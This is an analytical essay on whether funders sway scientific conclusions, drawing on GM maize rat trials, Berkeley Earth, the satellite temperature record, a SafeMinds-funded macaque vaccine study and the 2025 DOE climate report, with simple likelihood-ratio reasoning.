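This study had interested funders too. CRIIGEN, an organisation critical of GM crops, supported it and received money from a foundation that backed campaigns against them. *Advocacy Science* notes that Séralini chaired CRIIGEN's scientific board. The 2012 paper's acknowledgements also include an association whose backers included the supermarket chains Auchan and Carrefour. Carrefour labelled some of its food as GM-free.

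*Republished study* (Séralini, Clair and colleagues, 2014) describes a trial of 100 male and 100 female rats, divided into groups of ten. For each sex, one group ate ordinary maize, six ate diets containing 11%, 22% or 33% NK603, a GM maize, either sprayed with Roundup or unsprayed, and three drank water containing Roundup. Five of the ten females on ordinary maize developed mammary tumours, compared with six to nine of the ten in each GM-fed group.

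EFSA judged the study's design and statistics inadequate. In November 2013 the journal retracted the paper because its editor considered the results inconclusive, although the editor had found no fraud. Séralini, Mesnage and colleagues (2014) objected in *Conflicts of interests, confidentiality and censorship in health risk assessment* that the journal had given an editorial post to a former Monsanto employee who had complained about their study. Another journal republished the paper in 2014, and its editor wrote that republication implied no judgement of the paper's content.

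### What ten rats can show

Suppose half of all female rats of this strain develop mammary tumours whatever they eat. A group of ten then has a 17% chance of including at least seven rats with tumours. With six GM-fed groups, the chance that at least one group does is 68%.

All six GM-fed groups had more tumours than the control group, with 44 of the 60 GM-fed females affected. But all six comparisons used the same ten control rats. If the true tumour rate were 70% on any diet, a control group of ten would have five or fewer affected rats about 15% of the time. Most or all of the GM-fed groups would then look worse than the control group.

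If five of ten control rats have tumours, all ten rats in a treated group would need to have them for the difference to pass the usual 5% threshold on a standard test (Fisher's exact test). Nine of ten gives a p-value of 0.14. If the maize raised the true risk from 50% to 70%, all ten treated rats would develop tumours less than 3% of the time, so the study could neither establish a moderate effect nor rule one out.

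Séralini and colleagues acknowledged that a cancer study needs 50 rats of each sex per group, but said they had designed theirs to look for other kinds of long-term damage. They had used the same strain as Monsanto, the Sprague-Dawley rat, and taken blood measurements from the same number of animals per group, ten. Their complaint about double standards is fair, because ten rats are too few to prove either harm or safety. The remedy was a larger and longer trial funded by neither side.

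### The public programmes

The European Union had funded research on GM organisms since the 1980s. In 2010 the European Commission summarized the results of more than 130 projects, which together spanned over 25 years and involved more than 500 independent research groups. It concluded that GM organisms were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred plants.

Many of the projects studied subjects such as effects on the environment or ways of detecting GM ingredients, although people often quote these figures as if they counted safety tests. Angelika Hilbeck and colleagues, in *No Scientific Consensus on GMO Safety* (2015), pointed out that none of the feeding studies in the Commission's section on food safety had tested a commercial crop or lasted longer than 90 days. The 130 projects are therefore weak evidence about the crops people eat. Three later programmes tested two of those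 crops, NK603 and MON810 (a maize that makes its own insecticide).

| Programme | Funder | Maize | Length of rat trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | European Union | MON810 | 90 days and one year |
| G-TwYST | European Union | NK603 | 90 days and two years |
| GMO90+ | French ecology ministry | MON810 and NK603 | Six months |

Zeljenková, Ambrušová and colleagues (2014), in *Ninety-day oral toxicity studies on two genetically modified maize MON810 varieties*, found no harm in the first GRACE trials. Testbiotech, a German group critical of GM crops, attacked how they had presented and interpreted the results. Steinberg (2014) answered the criticism point by point in *Response to a report and press release by Bauer-Panskus and Then*.

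The EU set up G-TwYST partly to address concerns Séralini had raised. Steinberg, van der Voet and colleagues (2019), in *Lack of adverse effects in subchronic and chronic toxicity/carcinogenicity studies*, describe its two-year trial of 720 rats. The rats ate one of five diets: ordinary maize, or feed with 11% or 33% NK603, sprayed or unsprayed. Each diet was given to 50 males and 50 females for the cancer study, and to 20 of each sex for a one-year study. The animal care staff did not know which diet was which, but the pathologist who examined the tissues did.

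The team published its draft plan before starting and invited more than 700 regulators, companies, campaigners and scientists to criticise it. Over the whole project, 70 people from 19 countries took part, and the team published their 158 written comments with its replies. At the critics' request, it added hormone measurements and another 90-day trial with 50% maize in the feed. It also put the raw data online. Publishing the plan lets outsiders see what changed. *Facilitating a transparent and tailored scientific discussion about the added value*, for example, lists a two-year cancer study of MON810 that does not appear in the final paper.

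### The two-year results

Steinberg and colleagues chose Wistar rats because that strain usually gets fewer spontaneous tumours than Séralini's. Even so, 22 of the 50 control females had mammary tumours, close to the five in ten in Séralini's study. Mammary tumours also occurred in 25 of the females fed the largest amount of unsprayed NK603 and 19 of those fed the largest amount of sprayed NK603. The larger groups seem to have mattered more than the change of strain.

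Séralini's team had also reported that two to three times as many females died in the treated groups as in the control group. In the new trial, 24 of the 50 control females died early, compared with 17 to 26 of the 50 in each GM-fed group. If the death rate had doubled, about 48 in each GM-fed group would have died early.

In one awkward result, 27 of 50 males on the most sprayed NK603 died early, compared with 18 of 50 controls (one-sided p = 0.03). Steinberg and colleagues attributed this to the rats' higher body weight, since heavier rats tend to die sooner of pituitary tumours, the most common cause of death in both groups. That isn't fully satisfying, because the diet might have caused the extra weight. Chance is a simpler explanation. The team made eight such comparisons, and if they were independent, at least one would reach p = 0.03 by luck about 22% of the time. Fewer females died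 early on the same diet than in their control group (17 against 24), so across both sexes the diet group had 44 early deaths out of 100 and the controls had 42.

The trial still could not have detected small effects. If 10% of control rats have a disease, a trial with 50 rats per group can reliably detect only about a threefold increase, and one with 100 per group a 2.4-fold increase. Steinberg and colleagues' results are good evidence against the dramatic harm that Séralini reported, but much weaker evidence against a 20% rise in a rare disease.

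GMO90+ scientists tried to get around this problem by looking for early biological changes instead of waiting for disease. They measured gene activity and the small molecules the body produces, and these differed between some of the diets. INRAE's *MON 810 and NK603 GM Maize* (2018) reports that they found no harmful effects in the liver, kidneys or reproductive organs, and the main paper, *The GMO90+ Project*, found no markers of ill health attributable to GM maize.

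GMWatch, a campaign group, complained that the researchers had dismissed statistically significant differences as biologically unimportant and that six months was too short. Inf'OGM, a French publication critical of GM crops, objected that all the diets, including those of the control rats, contained glyphosate, Roundup's active ingredient. The G-TwYST diets all contained it too, at low levels. This weakens both trials as tests of the herbicide, but much less as tests of the genetic modification.

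### How independent were the public funders?

A sceptic can say that governments want GM crops to succeed. The EU pays for biotechnology research, and EFSA had cleared NK603 in 2003, so finding harm would have been embarrassing. GRACE and G-TwYST shared a laboratory in Bratislava, a strain of rat and several scientists, so they are not two fully independent confirmations. Steinberg and colleagues also recommended against routine feeding trials for new GM crops, and skipping those trials would save the companies money.

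But the French government had banned farmers from growing MON810 in 2008, and evidence of harm would have helped it defend the ban. Its ecology ministry funded GMO90+, in which a different team reached the same conclusion. Testbiotech, which campaigns against lax regulation of GM crops, also accepted the main G-TwYST result, even though this went against its interest. It titled its commentary *Feeding study with genetically engineered maize NK603 does not provide evidence of adverse effects on the health of rats*. It also noted that a 2017 study of gene activity by Séralini's own group had failed to confirm the reported organ damage.

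### Is there a consensus?

Hilbeck and colleagues denied that scientists agree on GM safety, in a statement that more than 300 people signed. One of its authors had worked on Séralini's rat study. In a 2015 article, Sheldon Krimsky, who studied conflicts of interest, called the consensus illusory and counted 26 animal studies reporting harm or uncertainty. The Nature Institute, another critic, cites a 2011 review that found roughly equal numbers of research groups on each side. These counts show disagreement, but they give a study with ten rats per group the same weight as one with fifty.

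In The NESS's *Scientific Consensus and Corporate Influence* (2015), Steven Novella argued that seed companies could hardly have bought a scientific consensus on GM food, since oil companies are far richer and still could not buy one against climate change. The argument is weaker than it sounds because a company's influence depends on how much of the research it pays for, and governments pay for most climate research.

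In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published a review of about 900 studies. Its committee found no substantiated evidence that the GM crops on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones, though it criticised many animal studies for being too small. The committee also compared disease trends in North America, where people had eaten GM food since the 1990s, with those in western Europe, where people had eaten little of it. It found no pattern that GM food would explain in cancer, obesity, diabetes, kidney disease and several other conditions. Such a comparison can miss small effects, but neither seed companies nor their critics produced the health statistics.

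Krimsky and Tim Schwab reported in 2017 that six of the committee's 20 members had financial ties to the industry, and that the Academies had not disclosed those ties. This is a good reason to rely more on the trials with open data than on the committee's judgement.

All these findings are about eating the crops. The same committee called glyphosate-resistant weeds a major problem for farmers and found little sign that GM crops had made national yields grow faster. Someone can accept the feeding trials and still oppose the crops because of resistant pests, seed prices or the power of seed companies. The trials also covered only two kinds of maize. For most other approved crops, the case for safety depends more on the companies' own studies and on comparisons of the plants' chemical composition.

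## Studies paid for by people who expected the opposite result

Some people have paid for research, or done it themselves, hoping to overturn a consensus, and ended up confirming it. The critics at Testbiotech accepted a maize trial that went against their campaign, but they had not paid for it. Exxon's climate modelling in the 1980s is a partial example, and there are clearer ones.

### Why a disappointing result keeps its weight

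Suppose a fair study finds an effect 90% of the time if the effect is real and 10% of the time if it isn't. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 90/10, or 9.

Now suppose the funder wants a positive result and turns half of the negative ones into positives, for example by pressing for a more favourable analysis. The study will then report the effect 95% of the time if it is real and 55% if it isn't, so the ratio falls to 1.7.

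If the funder wants a negative result and reverses half of the positives, the study will report the effect 45% of the time if it is real and 5% of the time if it isn't. Positive results become rarer, but the ratio is still 9. In general, if a fair study reports the effect with probability $a$ when it is real and $b$ when it isn't, and the funder reverses a share $s$ of unwelcome results, an unwelcome result has the ratio

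$$\frac{a(1-s)}{b(1-s)} = \frac{a}{b}.$$

So a result that disappoints its funder counts as much as one from a fair study, but no more. A result that pleases its funder loses most of its value as evidence.

If the funder didn't care about the answer, $s$ is zero and the study is fair. It is still good evidence about the effect, but it can't show that researchers resist pressure, because there wasn't any.

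It is a bigger problem if the researchers had already made up their minds. If they would report the effect 95% of the time when it is real and 80% of the time when it isn't, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.2, so their report is weak evidence for the effect, whatever the funder wanted.

Publicity can also mislead. Suppose funders who doubt an effect pay for 20 fair studies, each with a 10% chance of a false positive. Even if the effect doesn't exist, there is an 88% chance that at least one study will find it, and "sceptics' own study proves them wrong" makes a good headline. That study alone is very weak evidence for the effect, because at least one of the 20 would almost certainly find the effect if it were real, too. Readers can avoid being misled by counting all the studies that the doubters paid for.

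### Berkeley Earth

Richard Muller, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubted that climate scientists had handled the world's thermometer records properly. They used only some of the available stations, adjusted many of the readings, and included thermometers in growing cities. Muller (2012) wrote in *The Conversion of a Climate-Change Skeptic* that these problems had made him doubt "the very existence of global warming." In 2010 he and his daughter Elizabeth started the Berkeley Earth project to redo the analysis.

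The Charles Koch foundation gave the study $150,000, according to a copy of the donor list in bhotimes' *Financial Support* (2012). Koch's company refines oil, and his foundations had supported groups that opposed climate policy. The gift was about 24% of the roughly $623,000 raised for the first phase. The government-funded Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory gave slightly more, although Desdemona Despair's *Koch-funded study finds 2.5°F warming of land since 1750 is manmade* (2013) quotes a description of the foundation as the biggest single funder.

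The project's main innovation was in how it handled breaks in the records. Suppose a place warms by 0.1°C per decade, and someone moves its thermometer to a spot that is 1°C cooler. Six readings taken a decade apart might be 10.0, 10.1, 10.2, 9.3, 9.4 and 9.5°C. A line fitted through all six falls by about 0.16°C per decade, even though the place warmed throughout.

Other groups usually estimated the size of such a jump and adjusted the readings. Muller's team cut the record in two at the jump and treated the pieces as separate stations, a method they called the scalpel. They described each reading as

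$$d_i(t) = \theta(t) + b_i + w_i(t),$$

where $\theta(t)$ is the average land temperature at time $t$, $b_i$ is a fixed offset for piece $i$ (because it sits on a hill, say), and $w_i(t)$ is local weather and error. The computer estimates the offsets and the average together, so a move to a cooler spot changes only $b_i$. To fill in the map between stations, the team used a statistical technique called kriging, which relies most on nearby stations and avoids counting a cluster of them many times over.

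The scalpel can leave false warming in a temperature record. If the white shelter around a thermometer slowly gets dirty, the readings drift upwards until someone repaints it. Cutting the record at the repainting removes the sudden drop but keeps the earlier drift. Comparing different kinds of station can help show whether such errors matter. Skeptical Science notes that the project found at least as much warming at rural stations as at urban and more poorly sited ones.

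In October 2011 the team reported that the world's land was about 0.9°C warmer in the 2000s than in the 1950s, which matched the existing records. The following July, Muller extended the record back to the 1750s, put the land's warming since then at about 1.4°C, and wrote that humans were "almost entirely the cause."

The second conclusion had weaker support than the first. The team reached it by fitting a curve to the temperatures using carbon dioxide levels and volcanic eruptions, and found that adding changes in the sun did not improve the fit. But many things have risen steadily since the 1750s, so a good fit can't by itself identify carbon dioxide as the cause. The climatologist Judith Curry, who had worked on the 2011 papers, declined to co-author the new one and called its analysis far too simple.

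The Koch foundation probably wasn't disappointed. It stated in *Foundation Statement on Berkeley Earth Surface Temperature Project* that grant recipients "hold full control over their findings." In an interview excerpt that the Charles Koch Foundation (2017) posted, Muller said the foundation was not upset and had always wanted more transparent science. By the algebra above, the temperature result has the same weight whether the foundation was hostile or indifferent.

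Muller's own leanings matter more, because the result would deserve less weight if he had leaned towards accepting warming all along. Some sceptics said he had never been one of them, and he had accepted human-caused warming in some statements before the project. But the team put its code and data online, as Climate Etc.'s *A new release from Berkeley Earth Surface Temperature* (2012) notes, so hostile experts could check the calculations for signs of bias.

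### Watts and the badly sited thermometers

Anthony Watts, a former television weather presenter who runs a sceptical website, had been enthusiastic about Berkeley Earth. According to Carbon Brief's *Sceptics make BEST U-turn as study indicates warming*, he visited the team and helped it choose stations. In March 2011 he promised to accept the team's result, "even if it proves my premise wrong."

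Anthony Watts believed that bad siting had exaggerated the measured warming. From 2007, more than 650 volunteers photographed American weather stations for him, and many of the thermometers were close to buildings, car parks and other heat sources. *On the reliability of the U.S. surface temperature record* (Menne, Williams and Palecki, 2010) tested his claim with a preliminary 40% of the survey and found no sign that poor siting had inflated the trend. However, the volunteers had started with stations near cities, and the sample contained few well-sited stations.

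Fall, Watts and colleagues repeated the test in *Analysis of the impacts of station exposure* (2011), using the finished survey of 1,007 stations, over 80% of the network. They graded each site on a scale the government had already adopted for another network. Only 80 stations received one of the top two grades, and 61 received the worst.

Poor siting did affect the readings. From 1979 to 2008, the recorded daily minimum rose too fast at the worst sites and the recorded daily maximum rose too slowly. These errors were about the same size, so they cancelled out in the average of the minimum and maximum. In the fully adjusted data, average temperature rose by about 0.32°C per decade whichever grade of station the researchers used.

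Watts and John Christy, another prominent sceptic, were co-authors, so the paper's finding went against its authors' interest, whoever paid for the work. The paper also supported part of Watts's complaint. In the raw data since 1895, the worst stations had warmed about twice as fast as the best, and the difference disappeared only after government scientists adjusted the data. People who distrust those adjustments could fairly ask for another check.

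A newer American network provides a check on the adjustments, because its designers chose sites without the old stations' problems. *Station Siting and U.S. Surface Temperature Trends* reports that the new network's national averages agree closely with the adjusted figures from the old stations. The new network has existed only since the 2000s, so it can't directly check the adjustments for earlier decades.

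In 2015 Watts and several colleagues tried again, using 410 U.S. stations that had not moved or changed their observation times. The best-sited stations had raw warming trends about two thirds as large as the others. Even if that estimate is right, it leaves a good deal of warming, and the United States covers only about 2% of the Earth's surface.

### The satellite record

Satellites avoid the siting problem. Since 1989, Christy and Roy Spencer, at the University of Alabama in Huntsville, have kept a satellite temperature record that goes back to 1979. Both doubt that warming will be dangerous. Their research money comes from federal and state grants and contracts, according to UAH's *Global Temperature Report* (2026). The warming they report therefore goes against their own views rather than a funder's wishes.

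*UAH v6.1 Global Temperature Update for May, 2026* (Spencer, 2026) gives a warming trend of 0.16°C per decade from January 1979 to May 2026, or about 0.76°C in total. The warming rate is higher over land (0.22°C per decade) than over the oceans (0.13°C). The satellites measure the lowest eight kilometres or so of the atmosphere, so these figures needn't match thermometer readings exactly.

In the 1990s, Christy and Spencer's satellite temperature record showed slight cooling, and sceptics cited it often. Other scientists then found that the satellites were slowly losing height, which made the air seem to cool, and that Christy and Spencer had miscorrected for changes in the time of day at which the satellites passed over each place. Fixing these errors raised the trend. A rival team that uses much of the same satellite data still finds more warming, so it is hard to argue that Christy and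 Spencer are exaggerating it.

The Berkeley Earth and UAH satellite records both show decades of warming, but they can rank individual months differently. *October 2026 Temperature Update* (Rohde, 2026) reports that Berkeley Earth measured the warmest October on record, during an exceptionally strong El Niño (a natural warming of the tropical Pacific). *UAH v6.1 Global Temperature Update for October, 2026*, published on Watts's site, puts the satellite figure for that month at 0.69°C above the 1991–2020 average. That was lower than the satellite figure for October 2024, which was 0.75°C.

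### The macaque study

SafeMinds, an American group that suspects vaccines of causing autism, gave about $250,000 towards an experiment on monkeys, according to Skepchick's *Killing Monkeys to Prove Vaccines STILL Don't Cause Autism*. It had some reason to expect the result it wanted, because Laura Hewitson, one of the researchers, had already published several small macaque studies that claimed to find harm from vaccines. One of those studies was withdrawn, according to Respectful Insolence's *Three dozen dead macaque monkeys later, vaccines still don't cause autism* (2015).

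The new experiment used 79 infant male macaques in six groups of 12 to 16:

- injections of salt water only;
- the American childhood vaccines of the 1990s, many of which contained thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative;
- the same vaccines on a faster schedule, because monkeys grow up faster than children;
- only the vaccines containing thimerosal;
- only the MMR vaccine;
- the larger 2008 schedule.

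*Administration of thimerosal-containing vaccines to infant rhesus macaques* (Gadad, Li and colleagues, 2015) examined the animals' social behaviour, along with cells and proteins in three brain regions where other researchers had reported differences in people with autism. It found no abnormal brain changes in monkeys given the 1990s or 2008 vaccine schedules, and no significant differences in negative social behaviour between vaccinated monkeys and controls. A companion paper, *Examination of the Safety of Pediatric Vaccine Schedules* (Curtis, Liberato and colleagues, 2015), covered development and learning as well as social behaviour. It also reported no adverse effects, according to *Pediatric Vaccines and Neurodevelopment* (Barrett, 2015). Hewitson was an author of both papers, and their results went against her earlier claims as well as her funder's hopes.

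SafeMinds did not accept the result. Its president, Sallie Bernard, told Newsweek that the data might include individual animals that had reacted badly, and she asked for a re-analysis. According to IFLScience's *Anti-Vaxxers Fund Study Finds Zero Link Between Vaccinations and Autism*, the researchers said they had already given the data to an independent statistician. Left Brain Right Brain's *Anti-Vaxxers Accidentally Fund a Study Showing No Link Between Autism and Vaccines* (2015) points out that SafeMinds knew about the methods and had approved of them.

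Bernard was right that a study of this size can miss a rare reaction. If vaccines harmed one monkey in 100, there would be a 53% chance that none of the 63 vaccinated animals was affected. If they harmed one in ten, the chance would be about 0.1%. The experiment is good evidence against common harm, as long as monkeys react as children do, but the Danish registers are much better for detecting rare harm. The fact that the study could have missed a rare reaction isn't evidence that one occurred, and SafeMinds could have calculated these chances before it paid for the study.

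### Cigarette money and the American Medical Association

In February 1964, weeks after the Surgeon General's report on smoking, the American Medical Association's research foundation accepted an initial $10 million from six cigarette companies to study tobacco and health. Later that month, the association told the Federal Trade Commission that cigarette packets did not need warning labels.

A committee of scientists, not the companies, chose the projects. In 1978 it reported that most of the research it had funded supported the view that smoking plays an important part in chronic lung disease and is a grave danger to people who already have diseased coronary arteries.

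The programme is weaker evidence than it first appears. The committee's chairman, the pharmacologist Maurice Seevers, had been a member of the Surgeon General's committee, so he had already accepted that smoking caused lung cancer. By 1978 few doctors needed convincing. The companies probably cared more about the programme's existence than its findings, because for 14 years they could say that the doctors' own association was still investigating. Still, the programme shows that cigarette companies could not buy a favourable conclusion when other people controlled the research.

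### Who controlled the results, and how critics responded

The funders in the Berkeley, macaque and medical association cases seem to have had no power to block publication. Freddy Homburger, whose hamsters developed cancer of the larynx, had much less freedom under his contract with the tobacco industry's research council.

The researchers also made important choices before anyone saw the results. Fall and colleagues used an existing grading scale, SafeMinds had approved the macaque study's methods, and Watts had praised the scalpel before it produced a trend he disliked. This makes it harder to blame the methods afterwards. Berkeley Earth and the Alabama team also publish their data. Outsiders had less access to the macaque data, which left SafeMinds more room to suggest that something was hidden in them. Similarly, in nutrition research, a group that expected low-carbohydrate diets to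 work better paid for trials that mostly disappointed it.

Most of the disappointed critics kept their conclusion and raised new objections. When Muller gave Congress early results in March 2011 that agreed with the older records, sceptical bloggers reacted angrily and Watts complained about how people were reporting his promise, according to Salon's *How to make climate skeptics angry* (2011). That October, Muller's team announced its findings before peer review, and Watts called it a "rush to judgement," according to This Is Not Cool's *Spinning and Armwaving Deniers Decide How Best to Deny BEST* (2011). His complaint was fair, but it no longer applied once journals had reviewed and published the papers. PJ Media's *New Excitement in the Climate Change Controversy* (2012) reports that in July 2012, as Muller declared himself converted, Watts released a draft paper claiming that bad siting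 had inflated American warming after all. The draft had not corrected for changes in the time of day when observers read their thermometers.

Watts had also said, in a post that Grist quotes, that sceptics had always conceded some warming and disputed only its size, uncertainty and cause. If so, Berkeley Earth had addressed his question by measuring the size and the uncertainty.

A late objection can still be correct. Spencer now argues that urban growth accounts for about 60% of the warming since the late 1800s in the raw records of American urban and suburban stations. But he finds that this effect largely disappeared after about 1960, and says nobody knows how much of it the usual adjustments have already removed. Urban growth also can't explain the trend in his own satellite record, which begins in 1979 and uses no ground thermometers.

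## What happened when governments wanted a different answer on climate

Governments pay for most climate research, so tests with private funders like the Koch foundation cover only a small part of it. Elections provide another test. If federal money makes American scientists conclude that people are warming the planet dangerously, their conclusions should change when an administration that dislikes those conclusions takes control of the money.

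Scientists who fake results or hide their doubts could switch sides within months, but selection by funding might take a decade or more to change the field.

### The 2001 review

In March 2001 President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit emissions. In May the White House asked the National Academy of Sciences which parts of climate science were most and least certain, and whether the IPCC's summaries differed in substance from its full reports. An answer that stressed doubt would have helped the administration defend its decision.

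The National Academy of Sciences appointed eleven scientists, including James Hansen of NASA and Richard Lindzen. It paid for the study itself, according to the report's foreword (National Academy of Sciences, 2001). The White House wanted an answer in less than a month, so the panel mostly gave its members' judgments and did not set out the evidence in detail.

The National Research Council's *Climate Change Science* (2001) concluded that the changes of recent decades were "likely mostly due to human activities," though natural variability might account for a significant part. It generally agreed with the IPCC's scientific report but found that the IPCC's summary for policymakers put less emphasis on the reasons for uncertainty than the full report did. American lead authors told the Council's panel, however, that nobody had made changes without the senior authors' consent and that most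 of the changes had mattered little.

Lindzen (2001), in *Scientists' Report Doesn't Support the Kyoto Treaty*, objected to news coverage that called the panel unanimous. He agreed that the world had warmed by about half a degree in a century, that carbon dioxide had risen, and that more of it was likely to warm the earth, but he denied that anyone could confidently attribute past warming to carbon dioxide. His article shows that the panel was less united than reporters had said, but the White House did not get an answer that suited it.

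Bush had been president for only four months, and the panel's members had built their careers under earlier administrations. The review is therefore decent evidence that scientists don't just say whatever the current government wants, but it is hardly any evidence against selection by funding.

### Five authors chosen by the Energy Secretary

In 2025 the Trump administration chose the scientists itself. Energy Secretary Chris Wright recruited John Christy and Roy Spencer, who keep the Alabama satellite record; the climatologist Judith Curry; Steven Koonin, a physicist at Stanford's Hoover Institution; and Ross McKitrick, a Canadian economist. All five were already known for criticising mainstream climate science.

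Their report, published on July 29, found that warming seemed less damaging to the economy than people commonly believe, and that US historical data did not support claims of more frequent or intense hurricanes, tornadoes, floods and droughts (Department of Energy, 2025). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cited the report more than 20 times when it proposed to repeal its "endangerment finding," the 2009 decision that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. Most federal climate rules depended on that decision.

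Wright got a different report by choosing different authors, without changing anyone's mind. In Holman and Bruner's account, drug companies did much the same by funding researchers who already favoured the quick method.

Donald Trump calls climate change a hoax, but Spencer (2025), who helped write the DOE report, wrote in *Some Thoughts on Our DOE Report* that recent warming is "likely mostly due to increasing CO2." He questioned whether it does much harm. In the same post he told readers to "follow the money," arguing that Congress pays scientists to study problems, not "non-problems." He also acknowledged that most of his own funding had come from the same climate budgets.

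### The rebuttal and the reply

More than 85 scientists responded to the Energy Department's report within the 30 days allowed for public comment. *Climate Experts' Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report* (Dessler and Kopp, 2025) summarised their objections. The scientists said the report's five authors had picked convenient data, such as temperatures in the US Corn Belt, which covers less than 1% of the planet. By their count, nearly 11% of the report's citations were to its authors' own work, compared with an average of 2.4% in the IPCC's latest report on the physical science.

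The hurricane scientist Kerry Emanuel made a more technical criticism in *Critique of Chapter 6 “Extreme Weather” in the DOE review* (2025). The five authors had correctly written that the number of hurricanes reaching the US coast showed no significant trend since 1920. Emanuel simulated 10,000 records of the same length, with an average of 2.2 hurricanes a year and a true increase of 20% built in. Only about 12% of the simulated records showed a statistically significant rise. So if hurricanes had really become 20% more common, researchers would still find no significant rise 88% of the time. If nothing had changed, they would find none about 97.5% of the time. The likelihood ratio is

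$$\frac{0.975}{0.88} \approx 1.1,$$

so the missing trend is almost no evidence against such an increase.

Scientists had firmly predicted wetter hurricanes and a larger share of very strong ones, but not more hurricanes overall. McKitrick says he put 12 pages of IPCC extracts into the extreme weather chapter, but Emanuel found that the hurricane section left out the IPCC's high-confidence statement that climate change increases hurricane rainfall.

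Curry (2025), in *DOE Climate Assessment Report*, praised the rebuttal as the kind of exchange the group had hoped to start, but said it gave her no reason to change any conclusion. She defended the Corn Belt example because the region is economically important and the models do badly there. She accepted some smaller criticisms, and had drafted a new paragraph on tornadoes and cut several sentences about the sun. The Japan Times (2025) reported that Koonin also welcomed the response.

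Curry was much harsher about the American Meteorological Society, which had listed five "foundational flaws" in the report. She asked whether it really wanted the government to cut the atmospheric research budget further, and suggested that it work with the administration. If climate scientists adjust their statements to protect their budgets, the society already had good reason to work with the administration when it criticized the report.

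The Energy Department's own scientists had even more reason to go along with the report. They worked for Wright and had about two days to review a draft. *Internal DOE Documents Confirm Climate Report Was Created to Justify Administration Policy* (Duffy 2026) identifies 29 passages that these reviewers called misleading, nine of which were then changed. Duffy worked in the Biden White House and was writing for the blog of a group that had sued over the report, so he is not a neutral source. But the reviewers' comments went against their employer's interest and were made before the public dispute began.

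In September the National Academies completed their own review, begun in response to the EPA's proposal. They reaffirmed the 2009 finding and called the matter "beyond scientific dispute," according to Chemnick (2025) in *DOE climate report could create problems for EPA*.

### The court ruling and the repeal

Two environmental groups had sued under a law that requires federal advisory committees to have balanced membership and to work in public. Wright disbanded the Climate Working Group in September and argued that this made the lawsuit moot. On January 30, 2026, Judge William Young ruled that the Energy Department had broken the law, as Bloomberg Law's *Climate Working Group Violated Federal Law, Court Declares* (2026) reported.

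In *Clearing up some misconceptions about the DoE report*, McKitrick (2026) defended the group. He wrote that nobody had asked it for policy advice, that it had demanded and received complete editorial independence, and that it never met the EPA team working on the repeal. The group had asked the administration to publish the report separately from the EPA's proposal. He considered its process more open than the IPCC's because the group expected the public comments on its draft to appear before its replies. He also said the lawsuit had prevented its members from answering those comments as a group or publishing a revised report.

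Emails that the government had to release complicate this account. On April 19, 2025, an official told the authors that their "exact charge" was to update the science relevant to the endangerment finding. Five days later an official offered to include them in talks with the EPA, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration’s Secret “Climate Working Group” Violated Federal Law* (2026). The fund, one of the groups that sued, chose which emails to quote. They show that the authors knew what the report was for, but not that anyone dictated a conclusion.

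The judge ruled on how Wright had set up the group, not on its science. The errors that Emanuel and others described are a better reason to reject the report than the fact that a politician picked its authors. Rejecting it for that fact would be the same mistake as rejecting climate science because governments pay for it.

In February 2026 the EPA repealed the endangerment finding without using the report or reaching a new scientific conclusion. It argued that the Clean Air Act gives it no power to regulate vehicle emissions in response to global climate change. In a footnote, the agency said it "is not relying" on the report for any part of its decision, "in light of concerns raised by some commenters," as Inside Climate News' *Trump Administration Dropped Controversial Climate Report* pointed out. McKitrick argues that an agency without authority over greenhouse gases can't issue findings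 about them, so the EPA neither accepted nor rejected the group's work. Lawyers at Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program think the EPA probably dropped its scientific argument because it would have been hard to defend in court.

States, cities and environmental groups are challenging the repeal. According to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Menton, 2026), a commentary that supports the repeal, they complained in a July 29 motion that the EPA had replaced the report with a new analysis based on undisclosed methods.

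### What funders can change quickly

Governments do influence what scientists study. Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues (2026), in *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research*, compared scientists who had won grants from the Energy Department or the National Science Foundation (NSF) with similar scientists who had not. They used text analysis to measure how closely each scientist's papers matched the topic of the grant. After the award, the winners' work moved closer to that topic than the other group's did, as the funders intended. The shift was largest for ARPA-E, an energy programme that deliberately recruits scientists from other fields, and smaller for the NSF's general calls for proposals.

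A threat to funding can also change what researchers write, even when they have no grant to lose. In early 2025, federal agencies began flagging grant documents that contained words such as "diversity," "transgender" and "climate change." By January 2026, the NSF had cancelled or suspended 1,996 grants. *Science under Threat* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026) used this as a natural experiment on economists, who usually circulate their papers before journals review them.

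They collected 14,412 working papers from 2020 to 2025 and searched the abstracts for the listed words. Many of these words have innocent meanings in economics ("equity" can mean shares in a company), so a language model classified each use by its context. About 13.8% of the papers used a listed word in connection with gender, race or the environment. Rohner and colleagues then compared American universities that get an above-median share of their research money from the NSF with those that get less. If $H$ and $L$ are the shares of papers using the words at the two kinds of university, they estimated

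$$(H_{\text{after}} - H_{\text{before}}) - (L_{\text{after}} - L_{\text{before}}).$$

The result was a drop of 7.5 percentage points (p = 0.003), which is large for something found in only about one paper in seven. Comparing each economist with the same person's earlier papers gave a drop of 4.6 points, with weaker evidence (p = 0.059). Leaving out papers that acknowledged NSF money barely changed the first estimate. A comparison between British universities with more and less government research funding showed no significant change.

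Rohner and colleagues call this self-censorship, and it is the best evidence here that fear of funders keeps scientists quiet. But they measured only wording, and an economist who replaces "climate change" with a blander phrase may still report the same damage. Papers published in the first half of 2025 were usually well under way before the list existed, so some economists probably reworded their abstracts or held papers back. The estimates for the full texts also fell, but less clearly.

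### How soon conclusions could follow

The economists reacted within months. If climate scientists' conclusions depended on the same kind of pressure, some prominent groups of them should have begun changing their conclusions by now. The 85 or so people who wrote the rebuttal were mostly Americans, about 80% of them worked at universities, and roughly a third were early in their careers. Some asked Dessler and Kopp not to list their names, which suggests they saw a risk in defending the consensus.

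But these scientists were volunteers, so we can't infer from them how many colleagues disagreed or kept quiet. Scientists may also expect the next president to want something else, and for now other scientists judge most of their grant applications. Many governments pay for climate research, and an American who changed sides to please the US government would still have to persuade reviewers in Europe and Asia. Scientists' steadiness since January 2025 is therefore good evidence against large-scale faking, but weaker evidence against the milder charges.

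A longer comparison is somewhat better evidence against selection. Presidents who opposed mandatory limits on greenhouse gases held office for about half of the 24 years between the two Academies reviews, yet the Academies' conclusions became firmer. But Congress kept funding the research through most of those years, so the people and methods that a critic would blame never lost their support.

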